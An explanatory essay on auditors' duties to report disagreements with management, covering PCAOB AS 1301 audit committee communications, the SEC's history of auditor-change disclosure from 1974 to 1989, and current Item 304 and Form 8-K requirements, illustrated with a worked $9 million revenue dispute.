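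The paragraph excludes differences of opinion "based on incomplete facts or preliminary information" if the auditor resolves them by obtaining more facts before it issues its report. For example, an auditor might object to a sale because the customer doesn't seem to have accepted the goods, then drop the objection when the sales department finds the signed acceptance form. The auditor need not tell the committee about this, and the committee would soon stop listening if auditors reported every such misunderstanding.

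The exclusion applies if the auditor changed its view because it saw a document it had not seen before, since the standard does not count that as a disagreement. If both sides had the same facts all along and one of them gave way, the auditor must report the disagreement, however brief it was.

### Why auditors must report settled disputes

While the PCAOB was drafting the standard, one commenter suggested that auditors should report a resolved disagreement only if they thought it deserved the committee's attention. The PCAOB refused, saying that the requirement was not new and that a committee overseeing the accounts might need to know about "areas of tension" between the auditor and management. According to the SEC's notice, the PCAOB also reasoned that a company that changes auditors may have to disclose some resolved disagreements publicly, and the committee should already know about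 them by then.

Without this requirement, management could also keep any dispute from the committee by giving way at the last minute. A finance chief could propose an aggressive accounting treatment every year and withdraw it whenever the auditor objected. The accounts would be right each time, but the committee would not know that they were right only because the auditor had objected. That might matter to the committee when it reviews the finance chief's work or decides whether to keep the auditor.

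A dispute also counts as "resolved" when the auditor gives way. These disputes should worry directors most, but directors who are told only about open disputes would never hear about them. If the auditor has to describe how it came to accept management's treatment, a director can ask why it changed its mind.

This partly makes up for the habit, described by auditors in interviews, of settling disputes before they reach the committee. Auditors can still do that under AS 1301, but they must tell the committee afterwards, so the directors can at least question the settlement. The requirement probably also affects the negotiation, since both sides know that the directors should hear how it ended.

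### How the standard limits management's control over the message

AS 1301 lets management present some matters to the committee, such as the company's accounting policies and estimates. The auditor must take part in the discussion, confirm to the committee that management covered them adequately, and supply anything missing. But the auditor must report any disagreements itself.

Several other paragraphs cover information that management might prefer to withhold. Paragraph .04 says the auditor should discuss with the committee any significant issues it discussed with management in connection with its appointment or retention, including how it would apply accounting principles. For example, if a firm bidding for the audit told the finance chief that it saw no problem with a disputed accounting treatment, the committee should hear about that conversation. The auditor must also agree the terms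 of the audit with the committee. Before 2012, the standards had auditors agree them with management.

Under paragraph .15, the auditor should tell the committee about difficult or contentious matters on which it consulted people outside the audit team, if it reasonably determines that the matters are relevant to the committee's oversight. Large audit firms have central technical departments for such questions. A partner who consults one has usually met a problem that the team could not settle with the client, so the consultation is a useful sign of trouble even if the partner does not consider the matter a disagreement.

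Under paragraph .16, if the auditor knows that management has asked other accountants about a significant matter, and the auditor has a concern about that matter, it should give the committee its views. This requirement is aimed at opinion shopping, but it doesn't cover consultations the auditor doesn't know about.

The auditor must also give the committee the schedule of uncorrected misstatements that it gave management (paragraph .18). These are errors the auditor found and management left in the accounts because they seemed immaterial. Several commenters wanted auditors to provide only a summary, but the PCAOB thought a summary might not give the committee enough information. Either the auditor or management must explain to the committee why the errors were judged immaterial, and the auditor must warn the committee that the errors could cause material errors in later years. Management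 can't use the schedule to leave a material error in place, because the Securities Exchange Act requires the filed accounts to include all material corrections the auditor has identified.

Paragraph .21 requires the auditor to give the committee a draft of its report and discuss it. The 2012 version required this discussion only if the auditor expected to modify its opinion or add explanatory language. The committee now sees the draft every year, so it can comment on the wording before publication, as management can.

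Finally, the auditor should report significant difficulties in doing its work. Paragraph .23 lists delays by management, unavailable staff, unwillingness to provide information, unreasonable restrictions, an unreasonably short time to finish, unexpectedly extensive effort to get evidence, and management's refusal, when the auditor asks, to assess whether the company can survive. These difficulties can arise without any disagreement about accounting. For example, a finance department that delivers the contracts two days before the deadline makes it harder for the auditor to find accounting it would disagree with.

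### Form, records and timing

The auditor may report a disagreement orally or in writing (paragraph .25). Some commenters wanted the PCAOB to require all communications to be in writing. The PCAOB declined because it wanted a real conversation between auditors and directors, though it acknowledged that written material often makes complex subjects easier to follow. The BDO partner similarly told FM magazine that requiring everything in writing might make some communications slower and worse.

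Whichever form it chooses, the auditor must document the communication in its work papers, the file of evidence behind the audit. The record must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what was communicated. A note that "revenue was discussed" would not be enough. The PCAOB has also cut the time for completing the whole file from 45 days to 14, which gives the auditor less opportunity to revise its account later.

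Paragraph .26 requires the auditor to communicate with the committee in a timely manner and before issuing its report. The committee should hear sooner about matters that are more significant or need more follow-up. If waiting for a meeting would take too long, the auditor may first tell only the committee's chair, but it must still tell the full committee before issuing the report.

The PCAOB rejected commenters' requests to set earlier deadlines for particular subjects, such as requiring auditors to communicate certain matters before the company announces its earnings. Companies often announce their annual profit before the auditor signs the audit report. An auditor could therefore tell the committee about a dispute after investors had traded on the figures and still meet the final deadline, though the auditor might have trouble showing that the communication was timely.

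Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 260, which has similar requirements with a looser structure. Auditors must communicate significant matters that they discussed with management. The standard's guidance says these include disagreements, with much the same exception for incomplete facts. Auditors must report significant findings in writing if they judge that an oral report would be inadequate. Communication must be timely, but the standard sets no general deadline before the audit report. The standard is stricter in one respect, because it requires auditors to evaluate whether communication with the directors has worked in both directions. The PCAOB proposed the same requirement for American auditors but dropped it after many commenters said that one side could not judge this alone.

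### A $9 million disagreement

Suppose a software company's draft accounts show a pre-tax profit of $50 million for the year ending December 31. Just before year-end, the company signed a $12 million contract and booked the whole amount as revenue at signing. The auditor reads the contract in January and finds that most of the price is for services the company will provide over the next three years. The auditor concludes that only $3 million belongs in those accounts and that the company must defer the other $9 million. Leaving costs aside, this would reduce profit by 18%, to $41 million.

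The finance chief objects. The auditor consults its firm's technical department, which agrees with the audit team. Management asks another accounting firm, which sees nothing wrong with booking the full amount. The finance chief tells the auditor this, but the auditor suspects the other firm has seen only part of the contract. On February 6 the finance chief gives way and corrects the accounts. The company plans to announce its earnings on February 12, and the auditor plans to sign its report on February 26.

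The accounts are now right, and the auditor can give an unqualified opinion. It must still tell the committee about the disagreement, because a matter worth 18% of profit could be significant. The exclusion for incomplete facts doesn't apply, since both sides had the whole contract from the start and the auditor never changed its view.

The auditor should also give the committee its views on the question that management took to the other firm, because the auditor knows of that consultation and has a concern. It should report the consultation with its own technical department if it considers the matter relevant to the committee's oversight, and the relevance would be hard to deny here. If the auditor set out its objection in a material letter or memo to the finance chief, it must tell the committee about that document too.

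The $9 million will not appear on the schedule of uncorrected misstatements, because management corrected it. But paragraph .19 requires the auditor to report corrections of errors that might have gone undetected without the audit, and to discuss what they imply for the company's financial reporting. The committee may well ask why nobody in the finance department noticed the problem. If the reason is that the company's controls are seriously weak, the auditor must report this in writing.

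The auditor must do all this before signing on February 26. A careful auditor would call the chair in January, once it was clear that the finance chief would not accept the objection, and tell the other members before the earnings announcement. The committee could then question both sides while the matter was still open.

The auditor's file should show what the auditor told the committee, in enough detail for an outsider to follow. A good record would include the terms of the contract, the $9 million in dispute, each side's position, the consultations, and when management conceded (February 6). It would also include when the auditor spoke to the chair and the committee, and any slides or letters the auditor used.

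Investors would see a profit of $41 million and an unqualified opinion. If auditing the contract required especially difficult judgment, the auditor might also have to describe the contract in the published report as a critical audit matter, but would not have to mention that management had resisted the correction.

If the two sides had instead agreed to defer $6 million, reported profit would be $44 million. If the auditor still believed that $9 million was right, the remaining $3 million would be an uncorrected misstatement of about 7% of profit. Auditors often use 5% as a first rough guide to materiality, so the company would probably have to correct this too. To sign without a further correction, the auditor would have to decide that $3 million was immaterial after all, or that $6 million had been the right figure. It would then have a reason to remember its original view as preliminary.

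### Where the duty breaks down

The exclusion for preliminary information is probably the easiest way for an auditor to avoid reporting a disagreement, because the auditor decides whether its first position was firm and whether it later learned anything new. A missing contract page is clearly new information. A long memo in which the finance chief makes the case for a different reading of the same contract arguably isn't, but an auditor that wants to avoid an awkward meeting could treat it as such. Management will rarely object to that label, and the committee can't dispute it without knowing about the disagreement.

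Oral reports create a different problem because they can be vague. An audit partner might tell the committee that there was some discussion about revenue and that everyone was comfortable with the outcome, then record this as a communication about the $9 million dispute. The directors would not know there had been a dispute. The work papers are supposed to be detailed enough to expose such vagueness, but they belong to the auditor, and directors don't normally read them.

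An accurate report to the audit committee may still achieve little if it comes late. Directors who first hear of a dispute the evening before the filing deadline can insist on more time, but that may delay the annual report and make it harder for the company to raise money. Most will be inclined to accept whatever management and the auditor have agreed.

A committee may also hear everything in time to act and still do nothing. An auditor that concludes the committee's oversight is ineffective must tell the full board in writing. I don't expect many such letters, because the auditor would be complaining about the people who appoint it and set its fee.

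PCAOB inspectors, who review samples of completed audits, regularly find that auditors have not told committees everything they should. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that failures in audit committee communications and in the consideration of fraud were the most common deficiencies among those that did not cast doubt on the evidence for the audit opinion. Inspectors found these failures at all types of firms. Some auditors had not told the committee about significant risks or the assumptions behind important estimates, and some had not provided a complete list of uncorrected misstatements.

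The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2024), a staff paper for auditors of smaller companies, also reported "a large number of deficiencies" and listed six common ones. Two were failing to report serious control weaknesses and to provide the schedule of corrected misstatements, where the $9 million would appear. The other four concerned the company's dealings with related parties, its critical accounting policies, the audit plan, and the letter in which management confirms what it has told the auditor.

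Neither list includes unreported disagreements. Perhaps auditors report disagreements more reliably than other matters, since the duty is old and well known. But inspectors would also find this failure the hardest to detect, because an argument that nobody wrote down doesn't leave a visible gap in the file the way a missing required schedule does. The staff's figures on these failures show which standards the auditors broke, not what share of audits had a problem, so we can't use them to estimate how often committees go uninformed.

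Audit quality in general seems to be improving. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the PCAOB saw further improvement across a broad range of firms in its 2025 inspections. This is weak evidence about disagreements in particular.

Regulators do punish some failures. In June 2024 the PCAOB sanctioned the firm De Visser Gray for quality control violations involving audit committee communications, among other things (PCAOB, *All Oversight Updates*, 2024). The CAQ (2025) described an enforcement review which found that regulators were targeting these communications with sweeps, in which they pursue many firms over the same kind of violation.

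The affected audit committee may never hear about a failure that inspectors find. According to the SEC's notice, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the PCAOB from giving an audit committee nonpublic inspection findings, even about its own company's audit. The audit firm can share them, and the PCAOB encourages firms to discuss inspections with committees but cannot require it.

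## Why the SEC made auditor changes public, 1974 to 1989

Auditors report to the audit committee in private, so investors don't learn about disagreements from those reports, though they may learn something if the auditor leaves. Since 1971 the SEC has required companies to report a change of auditor on Form 8-K, the filing for significant events, and to disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. The SEC wanted to inform investors and to discourage companies from changing auditors to get more favorable accounting.

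Stirling Homex, a maker of factory-built housing, began looking for a new auditor in January 1971 because its own had resisted some of its accounting. The next month it hired Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, one of the largest firms. According to a 1975 SEC disciplinary case, Peat Marwick heard that the company and its investment bank simply wanted a big firm. Peat Marwick asked the former auditor whether there was any professional reason to refuse the work, but did not learn of the disagreements. The SEC concluded that nearly all of Stirling Homex's sales were improperly recorded or fictitious.

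### The 1974 memorandum

John C. Burton, the SEC's chief accountant, thought the most basic problem of auditor independence, at least in appearance, was that clients paid their auditors. But in a January 1974 speech, *The SEC and the Changing World of Accounting* (Burton, 1974), he opposed paying auditors from a central fund. He suggested that companies might appoint auditors for three or five years at a time and make more use of audit committees. Another idea came from the United Kingdom, where auditors had the right to attend shareholder meetings and to communicate with shareholders if the company replaced them.

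By October Burton had a set of proposals ready, and a staff member summarized them for one of the SEC's commissioners. According to Seamons (1974), in *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*, the proposals of "Sandy", as colleagues called Burton, were meant among other things to give auditors "more leverage" in their relationship with management. The memorandum, dated October 8, picked out four:

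- Companies would tell shareholders whether the present and former auditors were expected at the annual meeting, and whether they would make a statement.
- If a company changed auditors because of a disagreement, a footnote to its later accounts would show similar transactions as the former auditor would have treated them.
- The new auditor would state whether it had read the company's filings about the change and fully discussed them with the former auditor.
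- Companies would disclose how they chose their auditor.

Burton thought the meeting proposal would matter most after a dismissal, because the former auditor could put its case to the shareholders. But he had no ready answer when asked what auditors would say or what effect it would have.

The footnote proposal went further, since it would remove much of the benefit of opinion shopping. Suppose the software company had signed its $12 million contract in June and in September replaced its auditor with a firm that accepted the full amount as revenue. Under Burton's proposal, the company could still report the $12 million, but a footnote would have to show the accounts under the former auditor's method, with $9 million less revenue. Seamons's first reaction was that this could confuse investors. Burton replied that the requirement would mainly act as a deterrent and would rarely be used.

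The other two proposals called for a statement from the new auditor and a public description of how the company chose its auditor. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' filings, doubted that the statement would lead to more discussion, because the former auditor was not obliged to talk. Burton had tried to discuss such matters with former auditors, and they had refused. He readily admitted that companies often chose auditors "on the golf course, over dinner", or through some other connection. Having to describe the process publicly might push companies to create a proper one.

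More fundamentally, the Division questioned whether the SEC should use disclosure, as these proposals would, to change the relationship between a company and its auditor. Disclosure rules normally give investors information and leave them to act on it. Burton conceded that most of the proposals concerned substance rather than disclosure. Seamons thought they fitted the SEC's recent approach to accounting, and recommended publishing them for comment and examining them closely before adopting any.

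A disclosure rule can reasonably aim to give auditors leverage over companies, but its success is hard to observe because a company that keeps its auditor to avoid embarrassment has no auditor change to report.

### What the SEC adopted

The SEC published the proposals on October 11, 1974, and adopted an amended version on December 20 in Accounting Series Release No. 165. The adopted rules kept the disclosure about shareholder meetings, though no auditor had to attend or speak. They also kept the footnote, but allowed companies to ask the staff for a waiver if they and their new auditor believed the difference would not matter to investors. They do not include the new auditor's statement or the account of how the company chose its auditor. Companies had to name their audit committee's members or say that they had no committee, and the SEC expected this to draw attention to the lack of one.

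The release publicly stated the same purpose as the memorandum, to strengthen auditors' independence. The amendments also closed several gaps in the 1971 rule. Until then, a company had to report only when it hired a new auditor, which sometimes considerably delayed news of a serious disagreement. Now companies also had to report when the old auditor resigned, was dismissed or refused to stand for re-election. They had to disclose disagreements from the last two financial years and any months since, rather than from the last eighteen months.

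Some companies had described no disagreements, or had written only that none remained unresolved. The SEC clarified that companies must also describe a resolved disagreement if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been resolved. Only disagreements between the people responsible for the accounts and those responsible for the audit report counted, so an argument between junior staff did not.

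The SEC also wanted companies to read "disagreement" broadly. If an auditor left after telling management that the company's internal controls were too weak to produce reliable accounts, or that it could no longer trust what management told it, the SEC said the company should report a disagreement. The term was awkward because management might not have disputed the warning, and the SEC later created a separate category for such warnings.

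The former auditor could also respond to the company's account. The company had to ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agreed with that account, and file the letter with the Form 8-K. Under the old rule, a few companies had sent in their accounts of disagreements separately, where the public could not easily find them. If the company described a disagreement in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote, the former auditor could add its own view, normally in up to 200 words.

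### Narrower footnotes and missing disagreements

In 1976, Accounting Series Release No. 194 narrowed the SEC's footnote requirement. The 1974 version had required companies to disclose some past disagreements in a footnote to their accounts even if they had followed the former auditor's method. The SEC now required the footnote only if the new auditor had accepted something the former auditor had rejected. Most disagreements ended with the former auditor satisfied, and the SEC agreed that many harmless footnotes might lead readers to overlook the important ones. All nine comment letters supported the change.

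As Rietberg wrote, this release weakened the duty to describe resolved disagreements, but only for the notes to the accounts. Companies still had to describe these disagreements on Form 8-K, and the footnote requirement that remained was the one aimed at opinion shopping.

The bigger problem was that companies were not reporting disagreements. In Accounting Series Release No. 247, issued in May 1978, the SEC complained that reporting had seriously deteriorated. Some companies had stated that there were no disagreements, while their former auditors wrote in their letters that there were. These letters exposed the omissions, but this worked only if the auditor was willing to contradict a former client in public. If both sides kept quiet, the SEC had no filing to compare with the company's.

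The release also recorded objections to making companies explain why they had changed auditors. Opponents expected companies to give stock reasons such as "need a fresh look", and thought fear of libel suits would keep them from being candid. They also worried that companies might keep an unsatisfactory auditor to avoid the disclosure. This last objection is a problem for any rule of this kind, because protecting auditors who resist management may also protect auditors who do poor work.

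For filings made after July 31, 1978, the SEC required companies to say whether the board or its audit committee had recommended or approved a change of auditor. The SEC's *Adoption of Rule Requiring Disclosure of Approval of Auditor Changes* (1978) states that the aim was to help investors evaluate a company's relationship with its auditor. The rule did not give the committee any power over the decision.

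### Opinion shopping in the 1980s

Concern about auditor changes revived in the mid-1980s. Rietberg cites a National Association of Accountants survey that found auditor changes rose by 75% between 1981 and 1984. About 19% of the companies that changed auditors had recently received a qualified opinion or something similar, though none gave that as the reason for the change.

These figures don't show that opinion shopping rose by 75%, because companies also changed auditors for other reasons. Mergers between companies accounted for about a fifth of the changes in 1984. Audit firms were also competing hard on price, and one small venture capital company that had paid $40,000 to $45,000 a year for its audit got a bid of $12,500. But that competition gave auditors more reason to fear losing clients, so even changes made to save money could weaken the position of auditors who kept their clients.

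Two enforcement cases gave clearer evidence. In the Wade case of 1984, two savings and loan companies had dismissed their auditors and hired a firm that let them improperly postpone losses to later years. The SEC barred two of the new firm's partners for three years from any involvement with companies that file with the agency, and barred a third from all auditing and consulting for public companies.

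In April 1985 the SEC alleged that Broadview Financial had overstated its revenue and net income by about $4 million. The company had gone to four of the eight largest accounting firms, besides its original auditor, before finding an auditor that agreed with its accounting. Broadview restated its accounts without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The SEC threatened to prosecute the new auditor but took no action against it.

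Broadview had consulted several firms before choosing one, and the existing rule did not require companies to disclose such consultations. In July 1985 the SEC asked for comments on three ways to change this. One would have required a company that changed auditors to disclose whether it had asked other accountants about specific accounting questions, or had hired an auditor whose view differed from the former auditor's. A stricter option would have required disclosure whenever a company asked another accountant for an opinion, even if it kept its auditor. A third would have required a company that changed its accounting principles to name any accountants it had consulted beforehand.

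The response was overwhelmingly negative. Most respondents thought the profession's self-regulation was enough, and those who would accept more disclosure wanted it only after an actual change of auditor. The least popular option was the one that covered every consultation. Accountants pointed out that accounting involves judgment and that nobody objects when a patient asks a second doctor. Rietberg replied that patients want to find out what is wrong with them, while a company shopping for an opinion already knows which answer it wants. A medical opinion also mainly affects the patient who asked for it, but investors and lenders rely on an auditor's opinion.

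Rietberg's reply is right about opinion shopping, but some companies consult a second firm because they are unsure. A rule that exposed every such consultation would have discouraged these companies too. The profession preferred to regulate the firm giving the advice. In 1986 it adopted a standard, SAS 50, under which an accountant advising another firm's client should establish the purpose of the request and, if it involves a specific transaction, consult the client's own auditor.

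### The 1988 amendments

The SEC proposed new rules in June 1987 and adopted them in April 1988, effective May 20. It chose a version of the mildest 1985 option. A company that changed auditors had to disclose whether it had consulted its new auditor in the previous two years about specific accounting questions or about its disputes with the former auditor. The SEC dropped a proposal to cover consultations with other accountants who disagreed with the new auditor, so a company like Broadview would not have had to name every firm it had consulted.

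Companies also had to say whether the auditor had resigned, declined to stand again or been dismissed. They had to disclose four kinds of serious warning from the auditor, called reportable events, even if management had not disputed them. They also had to say whether they had allowed the former auditor to respond fully to its successor's questions about any disagreement. This partly met the objection to Burton's 1974 proposal about discussions between auditors, because a company that restricted those answers now had to disclose it. The SEC moved most of these requirements from Form 8-K to Item 304 of Regulation S-K, its general disclosure rules, where they remain in amended form.

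These disclosures still depended on the company filing on time. Alongside the amendments, the SEC proposed shorter deadlines for the Form 8-K and the departing auditor's letter, which it wanted companies to file within 48 hours of receiving it. The SEC adopted shorter deadlines in 1989.

The SEC's staff also wanted former auditors to give notice if a company was late in reporting a change of auditor. In 1974 the SEC had only suggested that a former auditor consider writing to the company, with a copy to the SEC, if the auditor knew that the company had not reported the change. Coulson (1988), the SEC's chief accountant, told the SEC's chairman in *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants* that he had asked the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to make such notices a professional duty. Coulson added that Congressman Ron Wyden might propose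 legislation on the matter.

In its reply, the AICPA (1988) objected to reports made only when a company was late. The former client might sue an auditor for defamation for sending one, and shareholders might sue an auditor for not sending one. The AICPA preferred that auditors notify the SEC every time they stopped working for a company, and asked its section for firms with SEC clients to consider such a rule. The notice would also have been less of an accusation, since auditors would send it even after a friendly parting. Coulson wanted a duty that covered all auditors, because fewer than half of the firms practicing before the SEC belonged to the section, although its members audited most of the companies.

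### Rietberg's alternative

Rietberg, writing just after the 1988 amendments, thought they only extended the existing remedy of disclosure. The company still chose and paid its auditor, so the auditor still had a reason to please it. Disclosure also did nothing to settle which accounting treatment was right, and it could make both sides less willing to admit a disagreement by marking it as shameful. The SEC had noted in 1985 that some auditors might rationalize the loss of a client to avoid ill will.

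Rietberg proposed separating the accounting question from the question of who keeps the client. Regional Accounting Issue Inquiry Centers, set up under the SEC's authority and run largely by the profession, would rule on disputed accounting treatments in particular cases. Teams of four or five people would decide within days or weeks. Most members would probably be accountants, but the centers might also include bankers, academics, investment analysts and people from the SEC. Filing fees and dues from accounting associations would pay for the centers.

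A ruling would bind the company in the case, whichever auditor it used, but would not set a precedent for others. In the Stirling Homex case, for example, the former auditor could have asked a center whether the company could record its sales so early. If the center had said no, the company could not have avoided the ruling by hiring Peat Marwick. A ruling would also protect an auditor from liability for following it, as long as the center had received all the relevant facts.

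The plan would have dealt well with open disputes, but a center could rule only on questions submitted to it, and an auditor that had already decided to give way would have had little reason to submit one. Rietberg expected the risk of lawsuits to push auditors into submitting doubtful cases, and suggested making both auditors and companies liable by statute if they did not. That might have worked for well-known controversies, but less well for quiet compromises over estimates.

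## What must be disclosed when an auditor leaves

The SEC never adopted Rietberg's plan and still relies on disclosure. When a company's auditor leaves, Item 4.01 of Form 8-K requires the company to report the change within days, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what it must tell investors. Unlike the rule on audit committees, these rules also cover American companies that file reports with the SEC but have no listed securities. Most foreign companies disclose a change of auditor in their annual reports instead of on Form 8-K.

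### The trigger and the deadline

A company must file a disclosure if it dismisses its auditor, or if the auditor resigns or declines to stand for reappointment, whatever the reason. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that this applies whether the company has fallen out irreparably with its auditor or only wants a new firm for the sake of appearances. Because the filing alone doesn't indicate trouble, investors have to read what it contains.

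The company must also report hiring the new auditor, which is a separate event. One filing can cover both the departure and the hiring if they happen close together, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley. Moving to an affiliate of the old firm, such as its office in another country, counts as a change if the affiliate is a separate legal entity.

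The company has four business days to file a Form 8-K. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023) explains that the count starts on the business day after the event. If the software company from the $9 million dispute dismisses its auditor on Wednesday, June 3, 2026, Thursday is day one and the filing is due by Tuesday, June 9. If the event falls on a weekend or holiday, the SEC counts the next business day as day one.

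The SEC (2008) requires a company to report an auditor's departure on a separate Form 8-K instead of waiting for its next annual or quarterly report. A company that files the form late can lose the use of Form S-3, as it can when its annual report is late.

The start of the four days is less clear, because companies often talk to other audit firms for months before deciding whether to switch. Sidley's *Down for the Account*, another law firm's note, quotes guidance that the line between discussing a change and giving notice of a decision depends on the facts. If a finance chief tells the audit partner that the company is considering a tender, the four days have probably not begun. Once the audit committee has voted to dismiss the firm and told the firm so, the company can hardly argue that they haven't.

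A company that decides to change auditors may have the current one finish its audit first. The company files when it makes the decision, and Cooley advises it to mention that an amendment may follow once the audit is complete. The SEC staff count the period for disclosing disputes up to the day the auditor leaves, so even a dispute in the auditor's last week has to be disclosed.

### How the auditor left and what it had reported

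The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and give the date. Cooley warns against vague phrases such as "parted ways". The distinction is useful to investors because an auditor that resigns gives up a fee, and investors may reasonably wonder why.

The company must also disclose whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or a qualification. The SEC rarely accepts accounts with any of these, but it does accept reports in which the auditor expressed substantial doubt that the company would survive, and the company must disclose those too. Investors can then see whether the company replaced its auditor soon after such a warning.

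The company must also state whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change, or whether the board did if there is no committee. Sarbanes-Oxley gave listed companies' audit committees the power to dismiss auditors, so those companies nearly always answer yes. Investors cannot tell from this answer whether the committee or the finance chief proposed the change.

### What counts as a disagreement

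The company must state whether it had any disagreements with the former auditor during its two latest financial years and the months since, even if there were none. Under Item 304, a disagreement is a difference of opinion about accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the accounts, or the scope or procedures of the audit. The difference must also pass two tests to count as a disagreement.

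To require disclosure, a disagreement must have arisen at decision-making level, between the people responsible for the company's accounts and the people responsible for the auditor's report. In practice, this usually means the finance chief or controller and the audit partner. They need not have argued. It is generally enough that the partner, or someone acting for the partner, told the company orally that the firm took a different view.

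The other test is how serious the matter was. The company must disclose a disagreement if the auditor would have mentioned the subject in its report had it not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. This requires judging what the auditor would have done, which is easy in the software company's case. If management had insisted on recording the extra $9 million, the auditor would have qualified its opinion or given an adverse one.

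Resolved disputes therefore count as disagreements, as the SEC staff's manual expressly states. Some law firms get this wrong. Cooley's checklist, for example, describes a disagreement as an "unresolved difference" that might have affected the auditor's report. The mistake is easy to make because the definition includes the words "if not resolved", which describe what would have happened without a settlement.

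With this error, the rule would cover very few disputes. If an auditor cannot resolve a serious dispute, it will not give an unqualified opinion, and the company then has no valid annual report. Nearly every serious dispute has therefore been settled by the time an audit is finished. Disputes remain unresolved mainly when the auditor leaves partway through its work. A company that followed the checklist would leave out the $9 million dispute, because management gave way in February.

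Item 304 has an exclusion much like the one in AS 1301. An initial difference based on incomplete facts does not count as a disagreement if further facts resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction and the company no longer disagrees. If management conceded only to get the accounts signed and still thinks it was right, the company cannot rely on the exclusion.

The two duties differ mainly in how serious a dispute has to be and in who reports it:

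| | Report to the audit committee (AS 1301) | Public filing (Item 304) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The auditor | The company, with a letter from the former auditor |
| When | In every audit, before the auditor issues its report | Only when the auditor leaves |
| How serious | Could be significant to the accounts or the auditor's report, alone or with others | The auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been resolved to its satisfaction |
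| Resolved disputes | Included | Included |

Suppose the software company and its auditor had also argued over an estimate worth $1.5 million, about 3% of profit. The auditor might well have told the committee, since the amount could be significant, especially alongside other disputes. But the auditor would probably have signed the same unqualified opinion even if management had refused to change the estimate, and in that case the dispute would not go into the public filing.

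### The four reportable events

The company must also disclose any reportable events from the same period, whether or not management disputed the auditor's warning. Item 304 lists four:

- The auditor told the company that it lacked the internal controls it needed to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor told the company that it could no longer rely on what management told it, or that it was unwilling to be associated with management's accounts.
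- The auditor told the company that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or that it had found information which, if investigated further, might undermine the accounts, an earlier audit report or its trust in management. The auditor then did not do the extra work, because it left or for some other reason.
- The auditor told the company that it had concluded that some information materially affected the reliability of the accounts or of an earlier audit report, and the issue was still not resolved to its satisfaction when it left.

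The last two differ in how much the auditor knew. If the software company's auditor asked to see every other contract signed in December, and the company dismissed the auditor before it could read them, the company would have to disclose the unfinished inquiry. If the auditor read the contracts and concluded that the company had overstated its revenue, the company would have to disclose that conclusion if the issue was still unresolved when the auditor left. If management disputed the conclusion, the company would report the matter as a disagreement and would not need to repeat it as a reportable event.

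Cooley treats a material weakness as a reportable event, meaning a flaw in internal controls serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that a material error will go undetected. A lesser flaw, called a significant deficiency, may not qualify. The software company could easily have a material weakness. The SEC staff's manual lists signs of one, including a material error that the auditor found and the company's own controls would have missed.

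All four events require the auditor to have told the company something. If an auditor has doubts about management but resigns without mentioning them, there is no reportable event. Auditors who want investors to learn of a concern after they resign or are dismissed therefore have a reason to raise it with the company before leaving.

For each disagreement or reportable event, the company must describe the matter and state whether the audit committee or the board discussed it with the auditor. This tells readers more than the committee's formal approval of the change does, because if the committee dismissed an auditor without discussing a serious dispute with it, the company must say so publicly.

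### The departing auditor's letter

The company writes the filing, so it could describe a dispute in its own favor or leave it out. The main check on this is a letter from the former auditor. The company must give the auditor a copy of its disclosures no later than the day it files them, and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must then file the letter as a public exhibit.

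The letter sometimes comes quickly. A routine 2008 filing, quoted on a blog by the legal training provider PLI, included a letter from KPMG dated four days after the company engaged a new auditor. If the letter is not ready, the company must request it as promptly as possible so that it can file the letter within ten business days of the original filing. Once the letter arrives, the company must file it within two business days, even if the ten-day deadline is further off. An auditor that needs more time can send an interim letter listing its main concerns, which the company must also file within two business days.

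If a company amends its disclosures for any reason, the SEC staff's manual requires an updated letter from the auditor on the new text, so the company can't get agreement to one version and then publish another. If the auditor refuses to write a letter, the company must disclose the refusal.

By the time the auditor writes the letter, it has already lost the client, so the fee no longer gives it a reason to stay silent. But it still has other clients and hopes to win more, and their finance chiefs may be wary of a firm that publicly contradicts a former client. It may also worry that the former client will sue. It is often easiest for the auditor to agree with a description that is accurate but gives little detail.

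Audit firms must also tell the SEC when they leave a client. After the exchange with Coulson in 1988, the profession's section for firms with SEC clients adopted the general notice that the AICPA had preferred. The PCAOB later kept the requirement for firms that had belonged to the section. Within five business days of the end of the relationship, the firm must write to its former client and copy the letter to the SEC's chief accountant. The letter gives no reasons, but it alerts the SEC that a Form 8-K is due, so the company cannot hide the change by failing to file.

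### What the new auditor must ask

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2610*, a firm may bid for an audit but should not accept it until it has questioned the former auditor and considered the answers. It should ask about disagreements over accounting or audit procedures, anything that bears on management's integrity, and what the former auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and internal controls. It should also ask about the company's dealings with related parties, any significant unusual transactions, and why the former auditor thinks the company changed auditors. A PCAOB staff paper restates these as plain questions for firms deciding whether to take on a client.

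The former auditor needs the company's consent to answer the new firm's questions, because what it learned in the audit is confidential. The new firm should ask the company to let the former auditor respond fully. If the company refuses or sets limits, the new firm should ask why and take this into account when deciding whether to accept the work. Item 304 adds some public pressure by requiring the company to state, for each disagreement or reportable event in its filing, whether it has authorized the former auditor to answer the new firm fully. The company must also describe and explain any limits. A company that reports no disagreements or events does not have to make this statement.

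If the client consents, the former auditor should answer promptly and fully. It may hold back in unusual circumstances, such as a threatened lawsuit, but must then say clearly that its answer is limited. A firm in Peat Marwick's position with Stirling Homex would now have to ask the former auditor specifically about disagreements.

The new firm should also ask to see the former auditor's working papers. The former auditor customarily gives access but decides how much to show, and may show more if the new firm promises not to comment on the quality of the earlier audit or testify about it. This promise helps the new firm learn about its client, but it also makes outsiders less likely to hear about a poor audit.

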